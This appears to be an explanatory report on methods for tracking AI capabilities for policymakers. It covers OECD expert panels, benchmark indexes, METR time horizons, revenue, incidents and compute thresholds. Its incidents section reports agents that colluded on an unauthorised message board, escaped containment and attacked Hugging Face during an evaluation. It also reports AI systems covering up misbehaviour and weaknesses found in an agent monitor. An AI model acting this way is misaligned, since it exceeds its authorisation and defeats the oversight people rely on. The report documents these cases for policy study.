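Before the OECD had scales, it tried to compare AI with people by asking computer scientists whether AI could pass tests written for people. In a 2016 pilot, experts spent two days going through 113 questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, the OECD's test of literacy and numeracy. The questions use texts, pictures and numbers from work and everyday life. For each one, the experts answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could solve it. Since nobody sold a system that took such tests, they had to imagine a development team with one year and $1 million to build one from existing techniques.

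In 2021 the OECD repeated the exercise with the same instructions and a modified Delphi method, in which the experts filled in a survey and then met online for three hours. Both rounds relied on a core group of 10 to 15 people. According to the OECD's 2021 figures, a majority of the experts thought AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions and 66% of the numeracy questions, compared with 50% and 57% for the average adult. Giving some weight to "maybe" answers raised the numeracy figure to 73%.

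The literacy ratings were higher than in 2016, which made sense after five years of progress in language processing, and the experts agreed more closely. The numeracy ratings had fallen slightly since 2016, which did not make sense because computers had clearly not become worse at arithmetic. The experts also disagreed more about numeracy, and on an average question the majority was only 62%, short of two-thirds.

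The experts' ratings differed mostly because the question was unclear. Many said that a team could build a system for any given type of numeracy problem, but they didn't know how many types the imagined system had to handle or whether the team would see them in advance. Some rated a narrow system for these exact questions, while others rated the broad ability that the questions were supposed to represent. Some also thought $1 million was unrealistic for a commercial project. Yet in their written reasons and in the meeting, the experts largely agreed about what AI could do with numbers, so the ratings alone made them seem to disagree about AI more than they did.

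The panel also forecast that AI would solve the entire literacy and numeracy tests by 2026, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). A five-year horizon suited the experts because those in the pilot had felt surer about forecasts they could link to research already under way, and grant applications typically look five years ahead.

They were right, and AI probably reached that level well before the deadline. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that two versions of GPT did better than the average student on reading questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. By 2025 models were winning gold medals at the mathematical olympiad, which is far harder than everyday arithmetic. The OECD tested models directly on the school questions, so the evidence on the adult ones is indirect. A current model might still misread an occasional picture,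 but it would be surprising if it missed more than a few.

The forecast was wrong about how this would happen. The experts had been told to picture a team spending a year and $1 million on a system for one test. Instead, a general chatbot arrived that anyone could use for the test without building anything. A ministry that had planned around the panel's scenario could have had the date right and still been unprepared, because it would have expected each new use of AI to need its own project. The forecast was also easy to get right, because "by 2026" is correct however early the event comes.

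In 2022 the OECD tried to fix the instructions. Experts now received a document that described the test, explained what made its questions hard and gave examples. They had to outline a single AI system that could learn from the examples, then say how confident they were that it could answer the remaining questions. The OECD used this approach to repeat the numeracy ratings and collect new ones for PISA science questions. The experts found the task clearer, but their ratings still varied widely.

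The OECD also tested whether a much larger panel would help. Baret and colleagues approached 170 experienced computer scientists, most recommended by the core group, and recruited 19 graduate students through university forums. Of these 189, 63 answered the first message and 33 completed the survey. Fifteen of the 33 were students, so only 18 of the 170 experienced researchers finished, or about one in ten.

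Offering money raised the completion rate in an experiment by Baret and colleagues, who randomly divided the 44 experienced researchers who had answered into four groups of 11 and offered them €800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. More than half of those offered only money completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship, though with groups this small the difference may be only four or five people. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. Participants said afterwards that their main motive had been interest in the subject.

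Panels are unlikely to get much larger than this. Elliott estimates in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that there are probably several hundred qualified experts worldwide, and each test takes them several hours. People in industry, who may know the newest systems best, often can't take part because of commercial secrecy. Fortunately, the large panel's results were no better than those of the small groups, and the small groups also explained their reasoning.

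The aggregated ratings were fairly accurate. The experts rated the science questions in the summer and autumn of 2022, around the time OpenAI released GPT-3.5, and their ratings closely matched how GPT-3.5 did on the same questions. Individual errors in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out. This is encouraging, but it is only one test of one model, and the experts had been rating an imaginary system trained for the purpose, not a general chatbot. Still, it suggests that a panel's average can be useful even when its members disagree.

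After the first online meeting, the OECD invited the experts to revise their ratings, a step in the Delphi method. None did, although many had said in the meeting how they would change them, and the OECD then dropped the offer. The recorded ratings therefore leave out the effect of the discussion, which the written conclusions include. An organiser could probably avoid this by holding the second vote before the meeting ends.

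The OECD also asked experts about practical tasks from occupational exams, such as a nurse moving a paralysed patient or an administrative assistant summarising a batch of emails. The experts weren't sure how far they could adapt a task to suit a machine, and some knew too little about the jobs to see what made the tasks difficult. They found it easier to discuss the separate abilities that a task required. But when the OECD asked them to rate those abilities separately, the levels were too vague, and people confused AI's level of ability with the level the task required. The scales released in 2025 have the concrete descriptions that this attempt lacked.

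### Why the OECD turned to test results

After these trials, the OECD stopped relying mainly on experts to guess how AI would do on human tests. Repeating the exercise every few years would have cost far more than it had expected. The experts had pointed out that tests for people measure the differences that matter between people, which may not be the ones that matter for AI. They also cited benchmarks and competitions whenever they explained a rating, so it made sense to look at those results directly and use experts to choose and interpret them.

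Elliott argues that the best source of evidence changes as AI improves. While a task is far too hard for AI, nobody builds a test for it, so expert judgement is the only evidence, and experts should mostly agree. Once researchers start working on the task, test results appear, and these are better evidence than the judgement of an expert who missed last month's results. When AI has mastered the task, researchers lose interest and stop testing, so judgement is again the only source. Adult literacy and numeracy have probably reached that last stage, which would explain why the evidence on the 2026 forecast has to come from harder tests.

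If Elliott is right, panels are weakest where AI is improving fastest, which is often where governments most need information. The monthly survey the OECD planned would cover abilities that benchmarks don't yet measure, which is where experts are likely to be most useful, according to his argument. It could also avoid the worst of the recruitment problem, since agreeing or disagreeing with a few short statements takes minutes rather than hours.

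## Building a running record from tests

Where good tests exist, a government can track an ability without convening a panel, by running the tests whenever a company releases a new model and recording the scores. Making this month's score comparable with one from two years ago is harder, because the models, the software around them and the tests all change.

The tests change because models eventually score too high for them to measure further progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, among the hardest benchmarks in its data. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on a second version of Tier 4. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a government that wants a ten-year record should expect to replace every test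 in it several times.

### Keeping the scores comparable

The decision a government faces determines which abilities to test. For each ability, the record needs tests at several levels of difficulty, including at least one that the best current model mostly fails. Tests that mix easy and hard questions also help, because their scores rise slowly as models improve and can separate weak models from strong ones for longer. If all the questions are about equally hard, scores jump from near zero to near 100% within one or two generations of models.

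Each entry should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The first two examples in this table come from Epoch AI's data, and the six attempts follow METR's standard practice.

| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version and effort setting | GPT-5 mini, version of 7 August 2025, medium effort | One product name covers several settings with different scores |
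| Benchmark version | FrontierMath, private questions, version of 28 February 2025 | A corrected test looks like a change in the models |
| Software and tools | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Better tools look like a better model |
| Spending | Token limit and cost per task | A bigger budget looks like a better model |
| Number of attempts | Six per task | One lucky run counts as an ability |
| Dates | Day of release and day of test | A late test makes progress look slower than it was |

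When METR replaced its testing program, Vivaria, with AISI's open-source program, Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both to measure how the software affected results. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's time horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was longer in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but that difference could easily be chance. METR was also changing its tasks at the time, and without this check nobody could have separated the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software.

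Spending matters partly because cost can fall while scores stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 67 on the Artificial Analysis coding index, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. A record of scores alone would miss this drop in cost, which would matter to a government worried about who can afford to misuse a model.

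Testers who use the same set-up for every model may not get the best out of each one. METR leans towards fitting the set-up to the model. It tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks the software that suits the model, and then runs the real test on separate tasks. A poor set-up is then less likely to hide an ability, but some of the difference between two models' results may come from their software. A government could reasonably do both, using a fixed set-up to track the trend and the best available set-up to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

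When evaluators replace a test, they should run the new one on old models too. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and revised 53, but it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed a lot of work to run with the new tools. The estimated time horizon fell 57% for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and rose 55% for GPT-5. Shifts like these shortened METR's estimated doubling time, although the models had not changed. Companies withdraw old models, so a government should run a promising new test on them as soon as the test appears.

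The record also needs a log of corrections. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the fix lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A briefing written in February would have quoted the higher number, and its readers should be able to find out why the estimate changed.

### How a capability index joins tests together

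Replacing tests one after another produces a chain of short series, and a capability index combines them into one long series. Epoch AI's index, which covers 41 benchmarks, uses the method that Ho and colleagues describe. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its capability rises further, its score approaches 100%, and α determines how quickly. The formula is easier to use when written in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score:

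log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of a US school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a harder test. The smaller GPT-5 nano, with an index value of about 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searched for the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The team left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would do little to link the tests together. The calculation uses no release dates, so a rising trend in the results can't come from an assumption that newer models are better.

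The units are arbitrary. If every capability and difficulty went up by 10, the predicted scores would stay the same, since only the difference between them matters. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. Epoch AI's public index uses the same kind of scale with larger numbers.

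This invented example shows how to link a new test to an old one. Models 1 and 2 take both tests, and model 3 takes only the new one.

| | Old test | New test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 50% | 18% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 88% | 38% | 2 |
| Model 3 | not run | 73% | 5 |

Suppose the old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 88% has log-odds of about 2, so these are the capabilities of models 1 and 2. On the new test, their log-odds are about −1.5 and −0.5. The log-odds rise by 1 when capability rises by 2, so the new test has a slope of 0.5. Model 1's capability is 1.5/0.5 = 3 units below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model 3's score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, so its capability is 3 + 1/0.5 = 5.

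Model 3 would have scored about 99% on the old test. Anyone using only that test would have seen gains of 38 percentage points from model 1 to model 2 and 11 from model 2 to model 3, and might have concluded that progress was slowing. On the joint scale, however, the first gain is 2 units and the second is 3.

This only works because two models took both tests. If only model 2 had taken both, its score could not have determined both the difficulty and the slope of the new test. An analyst who guessed that the slope was 1, as on the old test, would get a difficulty of 2.5 and a capability of 3.5 for model 3. The second step would then be 1.5 units, and progress would seem to have slowed after all. Two shared models are the minimum, and many more are better because real scores are noisy.

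### What the index leaves out

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index explained about 81% of the variation on average, so models that are good at one test are usually good at the others. But ability isn't a single number, as Ho and colleagues agree, and their data contain exceptions. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

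Separate indexes for separate fields can help. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A government that cares about hacking would probably learn more from the software index than from the general one.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new data. Their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well enough on them to show where the curve rises.

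In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable each possible value is. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the main benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

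Epoch AI's 99% probability accounts for noise in the scores it uses, but not for the possibility that a different set of tests would have been a better guide. Artificial Analysis's own general index puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 5 points. A government choosing between two closely matched models should look at tests of the task it has in mind and ignore small gaps on either index.

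*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) identifies a technical weakness in the new method. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually replace it with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9, and the data can't determine which is right. The problem grows as more models get perfect scores, which is another reason to retire a test before the best models reach its ceiling.

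### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value, because its unit is the time a task takes a person.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as a 4-hour task. When it has no reliable timings, it estimates the length. The professionals are new to each task, so a "4-hour task" is closer to what a new hire could do in 4 hours than to what someone who knew the project could do.

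The model then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of the human time in place of benchmark difficulty. If h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t follows from:

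log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

The 50% time horizon is h. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons determine its slope. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter, or about 2.45 doublings. A success rate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so the slope is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57.

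A model with a 4-hour horizon and the same slope has a 76% chance of completing a 1-hour task, because the task is two doublings shorter than the horizon and the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.57 = 1.14. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −1.14 and the chance is 24%. The table compares this model with one that has the same horizon but a steeper slope.

| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.57 | Success with slope 1 |
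| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 76% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 24% | 12% |
| 64 hours | 9% | 2% |

The 80% horizon is about 44 minutes for the first model and 92 minutes for the second. The horizon that matters depends on the decision. An attacker who can try the same break-in many times may need a model that succeeds only 24% of the time, while a tax office automating its casework would need a success rate far above 80%.

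A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model fails a task six times, a seventh try may well fail too.

### How solid the hours are

The human times are a weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in these times. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and including them raised horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. People also differ so much in speed that a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

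The doubling time is much more robust, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The growth rate could still be biased if METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they really are, and METR would be underestimating recent progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

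*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the straight-line relationship in METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate the shape of the relationship instead. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

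### Current horizons, and where the tasks run out

METR's estimates on the task set it introduced in January 2026 rise quickly, as does their uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
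| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR needs failures as well as successes to find the point where a model succeeds half the time. METR's David Rein stressed to Understanding AI that the Opus 4.6 measurement is "extremely noisy."

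Only 31 of the 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates. METR says that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. More long tasks would help, but timing them is expensive, since a single attempt at a 40-hour task takes someone a working week and may fail.

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every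 3.6 months. If Astra succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with task length at the same rate as GPT-5's, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, where software can't easily check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "a working week" describes tasks with a checkable result, and a manager who gives a model a week of open-ended research should expect less.

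### Whether progress has sped up since 2024

The index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, at 0.69 units a year, up from 0.35, but on its own this is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The real increase also fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

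The false alarms limit how much a policymaker can conclude from an alarm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up. Even if the method always detects a real speedup, an alarm raises that probability only to about 40%. That may be enough to start a review. The method is at least fast, detecting a doubling of the pace within two or three months in simulations with moderate noise.

Later data support the acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. That is about 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a year earlier. The score is also above the trend Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models before Astra, a trend already steeper than the one before late 2024. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point.

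Time horizons show the same trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

Fithian's flat stretch probably exaggerates growth in about 2023 and 2024, when models passed through the easy region between 2 and 30 minutes, but it can't explain the faster growth in 2025, after they had left that region. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to an hour, doubling about every 5.6 months. From then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 3.7 months, on tasks where each doubling should have been harder to achieve. The error bars on these horizons are wide,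 so the doubling times are rough.

It is less clear whether progress sped up again in late 2025. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the index. An outside reference page titled *Epoch AI* notes that this version relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on this version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's broader conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Almost all of that earlier period came after the change of pace in April 2024, so this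 would be a second acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests another reading of the published graph, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once when it introduced its larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-off jump would matter less for the future than a permanently steeper trend. But this reading still includes a steeper trend, and dprkay notes METR's earlier argument that a jump was not the whole explanation.

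The public horizon data don't show a second acceleration. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The latest estimate is about 110 days, which is slower if anything, although the change of tasks makes the comparison unreliable. The evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 is strong, because the index and the horizons agree and growth has continued on harder tasks. There is weaker evidence, mostly from one company, that the pace has doubled again since October 2025. A government deciding how early to start work on a rule should therefore assume a doubling time of about 4 months for checkable software tasks, and test whether its plan would still work at 2 months.

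## Adding evidence from paid work, use and inside the companies

METR's week-long tasks have results that someone can check, unlike much paid work. Some of its earlier tasks were even less like a job. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Public benchmarks also miss what happens when thousands of people or agents use a model at once, and they can't cover models that companies keep private. Paid projects, usage figures, revenue, incidents and company records can fill some of these gaps.

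### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task on their own, on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The projects include animations, architectural plans and small video games. They took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects on which human graders judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

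In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3% at high effort, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5.2's score by about 6 points either way, so its lead of about 20 points over the other two is too large to be due to chance.

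The 2025 score of 2.5% shows that a test can be too hard to be useful, just as a saturated test is too easy, because a score near zero doesn't show how close models came to succeeding. Models were winning gold medals in mathematics at the time, but a labour ministry that looked only at this score could have concluded that it had many years to prepare.

The index excludes projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes AI look better than it would across all freelance work. It also includes a lot of design and media work, so it may be a poor guide to clerical jobs. The delay is fairly short, since people only have to grade the results, but the projects date from 2025 or earlier. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients can hand over 41.3% of their projects, because they would have to check all the work to find out which projects the agent had got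 right.

### Use and revenue

Usage data show which tasks people give to AI. The first Anthropic Economic Index, from February 2025, sorted about a million conversations with Claude by type of work. Software and mathematics made up 37% of them, although only about 3% of US workers have jobs in those fields. The 37% share depends as much on who had signed up for Claude as on what Claude could do. Companies also decide when to publish such data and how to sort them.

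A survey can cover users of any company's products. METR (2026) asked people how much faster they worked with AI tools and how much more value they produced. It calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because they are cheap but people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

Revenue at least shows that customers think a product is worth paying for. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that prices are more likely to understate AI's value than overstate it, because open-source competitors keep them down. In May 2026, Todd estimated that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold so far in 2026.

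The total's growth rate can rise, as it appears to here, even if no single company's does. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

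Accounting rules can also distort revenue comparisons. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explained that somebody had adjusted the figure upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. An official who recorded $70 billion in September and $50 billion in October would have seen a 29% fall that never happened. Comparing the $50 billion with Anthropic's own figure would also have been a mistake, because the two companies count partner sales differently.

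The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. In those two months, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI released its papers on 372 open problems. Revenue can stay flat for months while capabilities rise, so it is a better guide to capabilities over years than over months.

### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

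One incident showed that hundreds of agents could organise themselves and escape the environment meant to contain them. A regulator could not have learned either from the scores in the previous sections, because a benchmark usually records only whether one agent finished one task.

The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence, because the public hears only about those that someone notices and discloses. METR's *Updates* warn that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The *Updates* also describe a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Incident counts are also hard to interpret because they tend to rise as more people use AI, even if the models stay the same.

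The delay depends on how quickly outsiders can investigate. It was about a month for the Hugging Face attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September.

### Why laws use training compute

Most of this evidence arrives after a company has built a model. Lawmakers wanted something they could check earlier, and many chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Companies can estimate it before they start training, and for years models trained with more compute were reliably more capable. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford to cross it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26.

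Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws relied on a weakening assumption, that models become more capable through scale in pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies had begun to find gains in other ways, such as having models reason for longer before they answer.

Lawmakers got a more direct reason to doubt the proxy in December 2026, when Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, yet they would fall below California's threshold, so the duties that apply to each new frontier model wouldn't apply to them. The law would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one larger model. Public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on them could have thought the law covered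 more models than it did.

Better training methods explain much of this. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability a year later. At that rate, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California's governor signed the law. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover a growing number of developers.

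Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company's total compute is probably a good guide to whether it can build the next frontier model, even though the compute used for one model is a poor guide to what that model can do.

### Perplexity, and why Kaplan objects to a limit based on it

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should track perplexity, a measure closer to capability that shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

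The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over the whole text, and a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

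OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be.

That range may not be far away. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits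 that its test uses only a small amount of text.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the current method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't include outside checks.

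A shared limit would also need comparable numbers, which don't exist yet. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and models that solve open problems. Companies could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also need to use the same text. Each company currently uses its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare only how fast the losses fall.

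Kaplan's main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

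GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but only the third-best capability score. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also argues that a company could shift a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A cap on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

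These are good reasons not to use loss alone as a limit, but they matter less if a government only wants a warning. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be, and companies can measure it before the later training stages. A sudden bend in a company's loss curve would be a sensible trigger for a review, even if nobody could compare its loss with another company's.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

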